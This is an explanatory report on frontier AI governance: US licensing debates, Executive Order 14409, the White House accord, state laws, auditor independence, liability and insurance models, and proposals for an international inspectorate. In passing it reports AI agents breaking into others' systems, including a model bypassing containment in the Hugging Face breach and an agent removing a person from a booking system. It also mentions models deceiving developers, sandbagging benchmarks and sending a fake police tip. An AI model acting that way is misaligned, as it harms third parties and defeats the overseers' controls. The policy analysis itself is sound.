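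In the Act's defence, the Commission can now run its own evaluations, and developers know more about their models than any official. But the incidents show that companies can miss or leave out a lot. Anthropic missed one of its four cases in its first search, and outsiders revealed the RubyGems case. An evaluation of a finished model wouldn't necessarily have uncovered either, because the evidence was in records of earlier tests. The power to demand documents is more useful here, though officials have to know what to ask for. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the labs, where they could see such records without waiting for a company to report an incident.

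## United States oversight of frontier AI

In 2023, researchers and some AI executives in the United States proposed requiring a licence for the most capable AI models, whereas the EU lets companies release models without prior approval. Congress never passed such a requirement, and President Trump expressly disclaimed licensing in his 2026 order on frontier models. Some analysts nonetheless think the government has licensed models in practice since June 2026.

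### The licensing proposals of 2023

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate hearing that a new agency should license AI models above a certain level of capability and revoke the licences of companies that broke its safety rules. Two months later Markus Anderljung and colleagues at universities, think tanks and AI companies published a fuller version of the proposal in *Frontier AI Regulation*.

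"Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety" (2023) gave three reasons for treating frontier models differently from other software. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, and developers may discover them only after release. Nobody knows how to reliably prevent misuse of a released model. And once one developer has built a model, others may soon copy, steal or download it. The paper proposed that the government set safety standards and require developers to register and report. The strictest way it discussed to enforce the standards was licensing, which would require a developer to get permission to release a frontier model, and perhaps to train one.

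The main argument for licensing is that it works before harm happens. An airline can't carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until a regulator has certified it, and the manufacturer has to produce the evidence. Requiring developers to produce the evidence would suit AI too, because a developer knows far more about its model than any official does.

Licensing also has serious disadvantages. The agency would need staff who understood frontier models, and most such people work for the companies it would regulate. That would make regulatory capture easier, and some critics suspected that Altman supported licensing for this reason. Delay is another problem. The US drug regulator aims to finish a standard review in about ten months, which is longer than many AI models stay at the frontier. If a licence required developers to monitor their users, they could not publish a model's weights, so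 a few companies would control the technology.

In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed that an independent body issue licences for AI, but their plan never became law. A licensing law would face a challenge under the First Amendment, which probably protects a model's algorithms as speech but not its weights.

Later proposals tried to avoid these problems. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that the law should cover large AI developers rather than particular models or uses. Such a rule could apply to a model that a company uses only internally, like the unreleased one involved in the Hugging Face breach. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that private bodies under government supervision certify developers that volunteer, in exchange for protection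 from lawsuits over their customers' misuse. Developers wouldn't have to wait for permission, but one that didn't expect to be sued would have little reason to join.

### Executive Order 14409

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was unusually good at hacking. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2. According to the Hoover Institution, the order was a scaled-back version of a draft he had withdrawn.

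Much of the order is about defending government networks and fixing software flaws. The part on frontier models, in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a process that works roughly like this:

1. Officials develop classified benchmarks for the cyber abilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides which models count as "covered frontier models".
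2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is still building qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences.

The 30 days come before the partners get the model, so officials may see it well before the public does. The order doesn't specify what happens if they find something alarming. It also defines covered models only by their cyber abilities, so a model very good at designing pathogens but poor at hacking would not be covered. Biden's 2023 order also covered biological weapons and loss of control.

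The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Officials therefore can't use the order to require a licence, but it doesn't take away powers they have under other laws. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force two of Anthropic's models offline.

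The Congressional Research Service compares covered frontier models to the dual-use goods on the Wassenaar lists, such as sensors, lasers and avionics. In both cases the government wants to look at a technology early because it has civilian and military uses. But the Wassenaar lists are public, so an exporter can look up the speed or accuracy at which a product needs a licence. The benchmark for frontier models is classified, so a developer has to ask whether its model is covered. The export lists apply when something crosses a border or reaches a foreigner, whereas the order's review comes before a model is released to anyone.

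The Research Service identifies other weaknesses. The criteria for covered models could be too narrow, or the review too short to find the risks. The order provides no new money. It would also store sensitive details about many models in government systems, making them an attractive target for hackers. The government had some early access before the order, because Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to show major new models to the National Institute of Standards and Technology before and after release.

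### Is it licensing in practice?

In *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal website Lawfare, Adam Conner (2026) calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. Conner works on technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, whose *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* presents the evidence. On June 26, two weeks after the order to Anthropic, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. Altman called this "bad news" and said that the company had planned an open launch. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release.

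This isn't licensing in the usual sense, because no law forbids a company to release a model without approval. If OpenAI had refused the request, the government would have needed a legal power to stop it, and lawyers doubt that export law covers ordinary use of a model. But Anthropic had just lost two products to government action at about 90 minutes' notice, which would make such a request harder for any company planning a launch to refuse.

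The two cases show that the administration can delay a release without a licensing statute, though two cases in one month are weak evidence of a lasting system. Informal licensing also leaves companies without the protections of a formal system, in which applicants can read the criteria, expect a decision by a certain date, receive reasons and appeal. OpenAI had none of these protections when it faced some of the delays that licensing causes.

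Much of the arrangement is secret. The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but declined to publish it. According to Conner, outsiders don't know which models the framework covers, who has seen it, or whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Hiding the test questions is reasonable, because a developer who knew them could train a model to do well on them or to appear less capable than it is. But this doesn't justify hiding the procedure, such as who decides and how a company can contest the decision.

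The Center for American Progress worries that officials could show favouritism by giving one political party early access to a powerful model and denying it to the other, or by holding back one company's model while approving a rival's. These examples are hypothetical, and the think tank is a long-standing opponent of the president. But outsiders would struggle to notice if officials did this under an unpublished framework.

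### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, after a summer of incidents in which AI agents broke into other organisations' systems, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (which is now part of SpaceX). Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that the two-page document asks for:

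1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should stop models from getting into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator checks the controls too.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

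The layers make sense because each one can catch failures in the one before. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that several companies already had parts of the scheme. OpenAI had a mechanism that was supposed to keep its models off the open internet during tests, but the model behind the Hugging Face breach bypassed it. The outside auditor and the board committee are therefore probably more useful than another promise of internal controls.

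The accord has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "self-policing". Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce it. The Federal Trade Commission can sometimes punish a company for misleading consumers with a promise it doesn't keep, but Trump didn't include the commission among the agencies he said would deal with misuse. According to the accord, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomes the accord as a step towards self-regulation but notes that other questions about governing frontier AI remain open.

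In October Trump set up a "Super Intelligence Force" under the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). After the task force met the six companies in December, the White House published dates for the commitments (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By December 31, each company is supposed to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to hold a board committee meeting.

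The deadline for hiring auditors oddly falls a month before the deadline for the standards they will check. This could be useful if the auditors criticise weak standards while the companies are still drafting them, but an auditor who helps to write a standard is badly placed to judge it later. The auditors also have no deadline for finishing their work.

### What makes an auditor independent

The accord asks for independent assessments without defining who is qualified to make them or what independence means. Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, calls this a critical gap. In *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), she argues that two companies could both keep the promise with audits of very different quality. Her firm sells such audits and would benefit from stricter requirements, but her conditions are sensible:

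- The auditor must not have helped to design the controls, and must disclose other business with the company before starting.
- It needs access to enough evidence, and a scope that doesn't leave out the major risks.
- It needs criteria fixed in advance, and has to explain its methods.
- It must be free to report bad news, and somebody else should review the quality of its work.
- The report must state what the auditor left out, so that readers don't mistake a narrow finding for general approval.

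She also wants audit teams to combine engineers, who know how models behave and how attackers work, with traditional auditors, who know how to examine a company's controls and records.

Financial auditing shows why such rules matter. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned more from Enron in 2000 for consulting than for auditing, and it approved accounts that hid large debts. After Enron collapsed, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The act bars audit firms from selling most kinds of consulting to public companies they audit, requires a committee of independent directors to hire the auditor, and created a separate board to inspect audit firms. The AI accord includes a similar committee but no comparable inspections or ban on consulting.

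Experimental evidence also suggests that it matters who chooses and pays the auditor. Esther Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year trial in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Normally, auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit, even when the true figure was higher. The trial assigned some plants an auditor at random and paid these auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. Other inspectors repeated some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants polluted less.

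Assessing an AI model is much harder than measuring smoke from a chimney, so repeating an auditor's work would be harder for AI. But the basic conflict of interest is the same, because an auditor who hopes to be rehired next year has a reason to please the client, whether or not this year's fee depends on the result. An industry fund or a government office could assign auditors instead of letting AI companies choose them. With only six signatories, though, each would still be an important customer, and few firms have the skills to do the audits.

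Access may matter even more than payment. The evidence of Anthropic's fourth break-in was in old test records, so an auditor needs the right to see raw records and to choose which ones.

Standards for AI audits are starting to develop. Desai mentions a new service that combines an established security examination with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have also discussed an industry body that would test advanced models before release, as Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had proposed a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American stockbrokers regulate one another under government supervision. The Authority can fine brokers and expel them from the industry. A standards body for AI would need a law authorizing it to do the same.

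### California and New York

The binding American rules on frontier AI come from two states. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required outside audits and the ability to shut a model down, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In September 2025 he signed SB 53, a less strict law that relies on disclosure instead and took effect in January 2026.

SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in the Biden order. Most of its duties apply only to "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. The threshold for these duties therefore depends partly on the company, as Ball and Ramakrishnan recommend. A large developer must publish a safety framework that explains how it assesses catastrophic risks, protects its model weights and responds to incidents. It must also publish a report when it releases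 a new model, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

The law doesn't set a level of acceptable risk, so a company can write a weak framework. But it can be fined for breaking the framework it has published, which makes a voluntary promise enforceable. Enforceability is probably the law's most useful feature, though it also gives companies a reason to promise less.

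New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul insisted on changes that removed this ban and brought the act close to California's law. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the companies and publish an annual report.

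| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with most duties only for those with revenue over $500 million | Large developers, on much the same definition |
| What they publish | Safety framework and a report on each new model | Safety framework and similar information on models |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
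| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

These penalties are small. For a company with annual revenue of $40 billion, $1 million is 0.0025% of revenue, while the EU's maximum fine is 3%. Such a company would probably care more about the publicity or a court finding that it had misled the public.

SB 53 also defines an incident narrowly. A loss of control or theft of model weights counts if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. This helps explain why lawyers doubted that state law required OpenAI to report even the Hugging Face breach.

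The federal government wants to replace these laws. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order against state regulation of AI, and in March 2026 the administration asked Congress for a single national standard. An executive order can't repeal state laws, so although federal officials can challenge those laws in court or put conditions on some grants, they otherwise need Congress to act.

### Who could block a model under the bills in Congress

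Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. It would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In return, the leading developers would have faced an audit twice a year (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). Labour unions and consumer groups objected, and House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. Obernolte and Trahan later introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 (Restrepo, *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, 2026).

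In October, Politico published a rival draft that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers in confidence. The draft is unusually specific about when the government could block a model. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), there would have to be a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls. The government would have to prove this in court, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

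Most of the evidence would come from independent evaluators, who would register with the Commerce Department but would not need a licence. They would periodically examine companies and their models, and would report any imminent risk within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. The companies could pay them as long as the fee didn't depend on the findings. The Gujarat trial suggests that this safeguard is too weak if companies also choose their own evaluators.

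Safety advocates were angry about Anthropic's draft bill. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, calls it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it could make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is now. The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic said that the wording of this provision was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it. After losing two products because of a letter that contained no technical facts, the company had earlier asked for a fair process based on such facts, which a hearing before a judge would provide.

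The word "imminent" could keep officials from acting in time. Suppose an evaluator finds that a model could guide a novice through making a pathogen. Nobody may try for months, so a court could decide that the danger is real but not imminent. If the developer then published the weights, the release could not be undone. A better law might require only modest evidence for officials to order a short pause for testing, and something closer to Anthropic's standard for a lasting ban.

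The Center for American Progress similarly proposes that Congress let the executive branch temporarily restrict a model. Officials would have to disclose the restriction, companies could challenge it in court, and Congress might be able to overrule it. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) proposes a law requiring the government to test the most advanced models before release. Testing would be more certain than under the voluntary scheme, because companies couldn't decline it.

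The instruments differ most in who can stop a release:

| Instrument | Legal force | Trigger | Access | Power to stop a release | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Binds agencies; voluntary for companies | Cyber ability above a classified threshold | Government, for up to 30 days before trusted partners | None | None |
| Export letter of June 2026 | Binding, though its legality is disputed | Officials' view that the models might reach foreign military intelligence | None required | Yes, within hours | Civil and criminal penalties |
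| White House accord | Voluntary | A company's signature | Auditor that the company hires | Only the company's own | None |
| SB 53 | State statute | 10^26 operations; usually also $500 million in revenue | Published documents and reports to the state | None | Up to $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | State statute, from January 2027 | Much the same as SB 53 | Published documents and reports to a state office | None | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
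| Anthropic's draft bill | Proposal | Imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or 50 casualties | Registered evaluators | Government, if it persuades a court | Block on release or use |

By early December 2026 Congress had passed none of the bills on frontier models. Duball reports that Trump still opposes federal legislation, and that House Speaker Mike Johnson thinks progress in AI has made Congress's earlier proposals obsolete. In September, however, Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (2026) reported that Republican and Democratic senators were preparing a safety bill together. The present Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill that hasn't passed by then will have to be reintroduced.

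## Liability and compulsory insurance

Congress hasn't passed a law on the release of frontier models, and some of President Trump's allies think it doesn't need to. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety is to make AI's creators liable for what they build (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). The legal experts Eastland consulted are less sure that existing law is strong enough (Eastland, 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*).

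Liability law decides who pays for harm after it happens. It can also prevent harm, because a company that expects to pay for its accidents has a reason to avoid them. Officials don't have to work out the best precautions in advance, which is an advantage in a field where companies know more than any regulator.

### Negligence and strict liability

In most American accident cases, the victim has to prove negligence, which means showing that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. Under strict liability, the defendant pays even if it was careful. Courts apply strict liability to "abnormally dangerous" activities, which are uncommon and create large risks for other people even when done carefully. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil gives blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger as examples, and he wants to treat frontier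 AI development in much the same way.

Suppose a safety test costs $2 million and would cut the chance of a $100 million accident from 5% to 2%. The test is worth running because it reduces expected harm by $3 million. Under negligence, a company that skips the test may have to pay for an accident if the victim can show that a reasonable company would have run it. A company that runs the test owes nothing for the accidents that still happen. Under strict liability, it also pays for those accidents, an expected $2 million, so it has a reason to consider whether to release the model at all.

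Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes a small case from Australia in which a man told his AI agent to find him a place in a full fitness class. The agent allegedly broke into the booking system and removed somebody else. In a negligence case, the user could say that he only asked for a place, and the developer could say that it had tested the model properly. The main US hacking law wouldn't help much either, because it requires proof of intent. Stanciuc reports Weil's warning that existing law might hold nobody responsible if an agent did something for which a person would be prosecuted.

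Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that American courts probably won't hold AI developers strictly liable if judges think the technology benefits society. Judges also consider how common an activity is. Using AI is very common but training a frontier model is not, so the result may depend on which activity a judge considers.

### When the harm is bigger than the company

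Neither rule works properly if the company can't pay. Suppose a company worth $10 billion runs a 0.1% risk of causing $1 trillion in harm:

expected harm = 0.1% × $1 trillion = $1 billion

expected liability = 0.1% × $10 billion = $10 million

The company can't lose more than it is worth, so liability exposes it to only 1% of the expected harm. Lawyers call such a company "judgment-proof". A $100 million safety programme that removed the risk would save society ten times its cost, but it would leave the owners $90 million worse off. A larger company would face more of the expected harm, but even one worth $500 billion would face only half.

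Executives may spend the $100 million anyway because they don't want to cause a disaster. But a less scrupulous competitor could keep the money.

### The Price-Anderson Act

In the 1950s, electricity companies were reluctant to build nuclear reactors without affordable insurance, and private insurers wouldn't cover the worst accidents. Congress responded by passing the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, and in 2024 it extended the scheme for new reactors to the end of 2065.

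The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) explains how the act combines compulsory insurance with a pool that all owners of large reactors fund. Each owner must buy as much liability insurance as the market offers, currently $500 million per site. If an accident costs more, the owners of all 95 reactors in the pool share the excess equally, up to a limit.

| Layer | Who pays | Most it can provide |
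|---|---|---|
| First | The insurer of the site | $500 million |
| Second | The owners of all 95 reactors, up to about $158 million each | $15.0 billion |
| Surcharge of 5% on the second layer | The same owners | About $750 million |
| Anything more | Congress decides | Not specified |

The first three layers add up to about $16.3 billion, and the industry owes nothing beyond that. The act also makes the reactor's owner take on all liability to the public, so a resident doesn't have to find out whether the operator, the designer or the maker of a valve was at fault. After a severe release of radiation, the owner must give up most of its legal defences.

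The second layer could take more than six years to pay in full, because an owner can't be charged more than $24.7 million per reactor in any one year.

The largest test so far was the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in 1979. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, insurers gave evacuated families money for living expenses and replaced lost wages for more than 600 individuals and families. They paid about $71 million in all, including legal costs, and the last lawsuit ended in 2003. The total was less than the $140 million then available in the first layer, so other reactor owners paid nothing. No American accident since then has reached the second layer either.

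The act is probably better at compensating victims than at encouraging care. In a $15.5 billion accident, a company that owned only the damaged reactor would pay $158 million into the pool, about 1% of the total and the same as a company with one reactor elsewhere in the country. It would also lose its reactor, which gives it a strong reason to be careful. Insurers add a little pressure. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) finds that they put considerable effort into pricing each site's risk, but the average premium for a single-reactor site is only about $1.1 million a year. Most of the pressure for safety comes from the NRC, which can refuse a licence or shut a reactor down.

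### Is the cap a subsidy?

Critics call the cap a subsidy because owners don't have to insure against the worst accidents. In 2008, Congressional Budget Office economists calculated its value as the difference between the premiums for full coverage and for coverage up to the cap, which they put at probably less than 1% of the cost of new nuclear capacity. Grist reports a much higher estimate of roughly $30 million per reactor per year in 1991 dollars, which it attributes to the government's Energy Information Administration. The estimates differ so much because they depend on the probability and cost of accidents that have hardly ever happened.

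The industry disagrees. In World Nuclear News' *US nuclear liability premiums adjusted*, the American Nuclear Society says that the commercial sector provides the insurance "at no cost to the public or the government". This is roughly true of the payments so far. But a guarantee has value even if nobody uses it, and without the cap, whoever provided it would have to charge for it. The NRC concluded in 1983 that the limits amounted to a subsidy, but didn't calculate its size.

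The 2011 Fukushima disaster has caused more than $90 billion in damage to the public. The Congressional Research Service calculates that liability for a similar American accident, with releases from three reactors at one site, would be capped at $47.8 billion. If the damage were as large, Congress would have to decide whether taxpayers should cover the rest or victims should go without compensation for it.

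### A satellite falls on Canada

Governments can be liable too. According to the UN's space office, UNOOSA, the Space Liability Convention of 1972 makes a state that launches an object "absolutely liable" for damage on the ground or to aircraft, but liable for damage in space only if it was at fault. The distinction makes sense because people on the ground cannot protect themselves. A state is responsible for launches from its territory, so it has a reason to supervise private rocket companies. The United States requires these companies to carry insurance for third-party claims, up to $500 million.

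On January 24, 1978, the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954, which carried a nuclear reactor, broke up over northern Canada. Canada said in its statement of claim (in JAXA's *Settlement of Claim between Canada and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*, 1981) that the Soviet Union gave no warning and was slow to answer questions about the reactor. Search teams found fragments, some lethally radioactive, across a huge area.

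Canada spent almost C$14 million on the clean-up. It claimed C$6,041,174.70, leaving out what it would have spent on staff and equipment anyway. *After the Fall*, a Canadian law journal article, calls the claim modest. Nobody had been hurt, so Canada argued that radioactive debris counted as damage to property. In April 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million, about half of the claim and a fifth of the cost, without expressly admitting liability.

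This is the only claim any state has made under the convention. It was unusually easy to prove, since the Soviet Union had announced the launch and one fragment had Cyrillic letters on it. A government that had to pay for harm caused abroad by AI models developed on its territory would have a similar reason to supervise developers, but victims might struggle to show where an agent came from. After the Hugging Face breach, the public learned whose agents were responsible when OpenAI came forward five days later.

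### Paying for near misses

Compensation is no use if a disaster leaves nobody able to pay it or nobody alive to receive it. Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI comes from such disasters. He proposes making companies pay before one happens. If a model causes a smaller accident that shows its developer was running an uninsurable risk, the court would add punitive damages to reflect that risk.

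The $10 billion company's expected liability falls short of the expected harm by $990 million. Suppose the same weakness in its model also has a 10% chance of causing a $50 million accident first. A court could close the gap by adding $9.9 billion in punitive damages after the smaller accident, since the company would then expect to pay an extra 10% × $9.9 billion = $990 million. The company could just about afford that award. But if the smaller accident had only a 1% chance of happening, the award would have to be $99 billion, which the company couldn't pay.

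Weil therefore proposes combining punitive damages with strict liability and compulsory insurance, with more insurance required for models with more dangerous capabilities. The Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* outlines the whole scheme.

US law would have to change a lot to allow this. Courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. The award in the example is 198 times the compensation. The Court has sometimes taken account of harm that could have happened, which would help Weil's argument. Even so, a jury would have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that didn't happen. If it estimated 0.01% instead of 0.1%, the award would fall to about $1 billion.

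Companies might also learn to prevent the small accidents that reveal a larger risk without making a catastrophe less likely. Weil accepts this danger and would award punitive damages only to the extent that the cheapest ways to prevent the small accident would also reduce the larger risk. This is a good principle, but the jury would also have to estimate how much those measures reduce the larger risk.

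Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung think liability should mostly fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that liability directly addresses the core problem, that developers create risks for other people. His case is strong for harms that a company can pay for. But if a catastrophe comes without a smaller accident first, his scheme depends on the threat of damages that no court ever gets to award, so some review before release would still be necessary.

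### Could insurers cover AI?

*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) considers civilian nuclear power the most direct parallel for AI liability. Nuclear power stations have identifiable owners and occasional accidents.

A pool is harder to fund when there are only a few frontier developers. Six companies could match the $16.3 billion nuclear pool by promising about $2.7 billion each, which the largest could afford. To cover $1 trillion, each would have to promise about $167 billion. A government would have to take on most of the risk above the pool, and AI companies would then receive the same disputed subsidy as reactor owners. European countries already share nuclear risk in this way. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) describes tiers under the Paris Convention of at least €700 million from private insurance, €500 million from the national government and €300 million from member states together.

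The same paper warns of disputes over what counts as an insurable "AI incident". Instruments can measure a release of radiation, but an insurer and a developer might disagree about whether an event such as the fake tip that Anthropic's models sent to police during testing qualifies. AI insurance is also hard to price. Insurers have decades of records on reactors, but records on last year's AI models may be of little use in predicting claims from next year's. One faulty model could also cause thousands of claims on the same day.

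*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) proposes four government measures to build a market for AI insurance. Ordinary American policies exclude nuclear accidents, but a special insurance pool covers them. If insurers exclude AI before anyone has created a similar pool, victims will depend on the responsible company's own assets for compensation.

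Compulsory insurance might still make developers safer if insurers inspected them and charged careless ones more. But an insurer whose policy pays at most $500 million has no financial reason to care whether an accident costs $1 billion or $1 trillion.

### Bills and lawsuits

Several American proposals would make it easier to sue over AI, and they differ mainly in whether a careful developer would have to pay.

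- The AI LEAD Act, from September 2025, would create a federal product-liability claim. Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies* announced it. Individuals, groups and attorneys general could sue.
- A Senate draft of March 2026 would give developers and deployers a duty to prevent foreseeable harm, as Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) explains.
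- Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would impose civil and criminal liability for hacking by AI agents (Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Developers would be liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills.
- Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make developers pay even if they took reasonable care. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that it would help third parties to sue.

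People are already suing under existing law. By August 2026 OpenAI faced a dozen lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to deaths, mental distress or a public nuisance. More than a dozen state attorneys general had also asked the company to preserve documents about the Hugging Face breach. The lawsuits may eventually establish what reasonable care means for an AI developer, but courts take years to decide cases about a technology that changes within months.

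### Proving who caused the harm

Strict liability removes the need to prove carelessness, but the victim still has to prove causation, which can decide the case. About 2,000 people near Three Mile Island sued over illnesses they blamed on radiation, and a federal judge dismissed their claims because there was too little evidence that they had received a harmful dose.

Liability is harder to establish for AI because nobody can fully explain a model's behaviour. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, argues that a court often doesn't need an explanation. If a self-driving car runs a red light, the court can infer fault from that alone. This approach works for an AI agent whose actions appear in a computer's records, but less well if a terrorist makes a pathogen with help from a chatbot, textbooks and a friend.

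The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, argues that victims can't see the design and safety choices made inside a lab. It also says developers use contracts to push responsibility onto smaller firms that can't test or fix the model. Channelling claims to the developer, as the Price-Anderson Act channels them to reactor owners, would prevent this. But it would be unfair to a developer whose customer had deliberately removed the safeguards. The AI LEAD Act would hold deployers responsible if they substantially modify a system or intentionally misuse it.

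The European Commission's proposed AI Liability Directive of 2022 would have made it easier for people harmed by AI systems to prove their claims. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presumed that a defendant's fault had caused a system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

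From December 9, 2026, a revised product-liability directive will fill part of the gap. It treats software as a product, so victims of a defective AI system won't have to prove negligence. Courts can also presume a defect or causation if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. Only individuals can claim under the directive, so a company in Hugging Face's position would have to rely on national law.

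### Would liability discourage useful AI?

Developers say open-ended liability would discourage innovation. Senator Cynthia Lummis made this argument in 2025 for a bill to protect AI developers from some lawsuits when trained professionals use their tools, unless the developers were reckless. The usual reply is that if a developer can't afford to pay for the harm its model does, perhaps nobody should release the model. The sponsors of the AI LEAD Act add that it doesn't dictate how companies build their products.

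This reply is incomplete because developers don't receive all the benefits either. Suppose releasing a model would produce $5 billion in benefits and $1 billion in harm, but its developer would earn only $800 million. Society would gain $4 billion, but a developer that had to pay for all the harm would lose $200 million, so it wouldn't release the model. Publishing weights is an extreme case, since the developer may earn almost nothing from other people's use of the model and can't stop them from misusing it.

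The Future of Life Institute's model bill would reduce the chilling effect by applying strict liability only to catastrophic harm from the most powerful systems, so it would not affect most developers. But developers are least likely to be able to pay for catastrophic harm, so such a law would do little without compulsory insurance or some other source of money.

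## Proposals for an AI inspectorate or a treaty ban

Liability law can't compensate anyone for a catastrophe that bankrupts the company responsible, and each country's courts have limited reach abroad. Some researchers, diplomats and AI executives therefore want an international body, often called an "IAEA for AI", to inspect AI developers. Others would use inspections to enforce a treaty that bans the most dangerous work.

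### From a slogan to four kinds of institution

In May 2023 OpenAI's leaders wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work. They wanted an authority that could inspect the most powerful systems, have them audited and restrict how companies released them. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said in June that he favoured an agency modelled on the IAEA, but that only member states could create one.

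The comparison left open what the agency would do. In July 2023 Ho and colleagues sorted the possibilities into four types of institution.

| Institution | Purpose | Similar bodies | Main difficulties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Establish what scientists know about risks and opportunities | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | Little settled science; political pressure |
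| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set standards, help governments apply them and perhaps check compliance | IAEA, International Civil Aviation Organization, Financial Action Task Force | Keeping up with the technology; persuading states to join |
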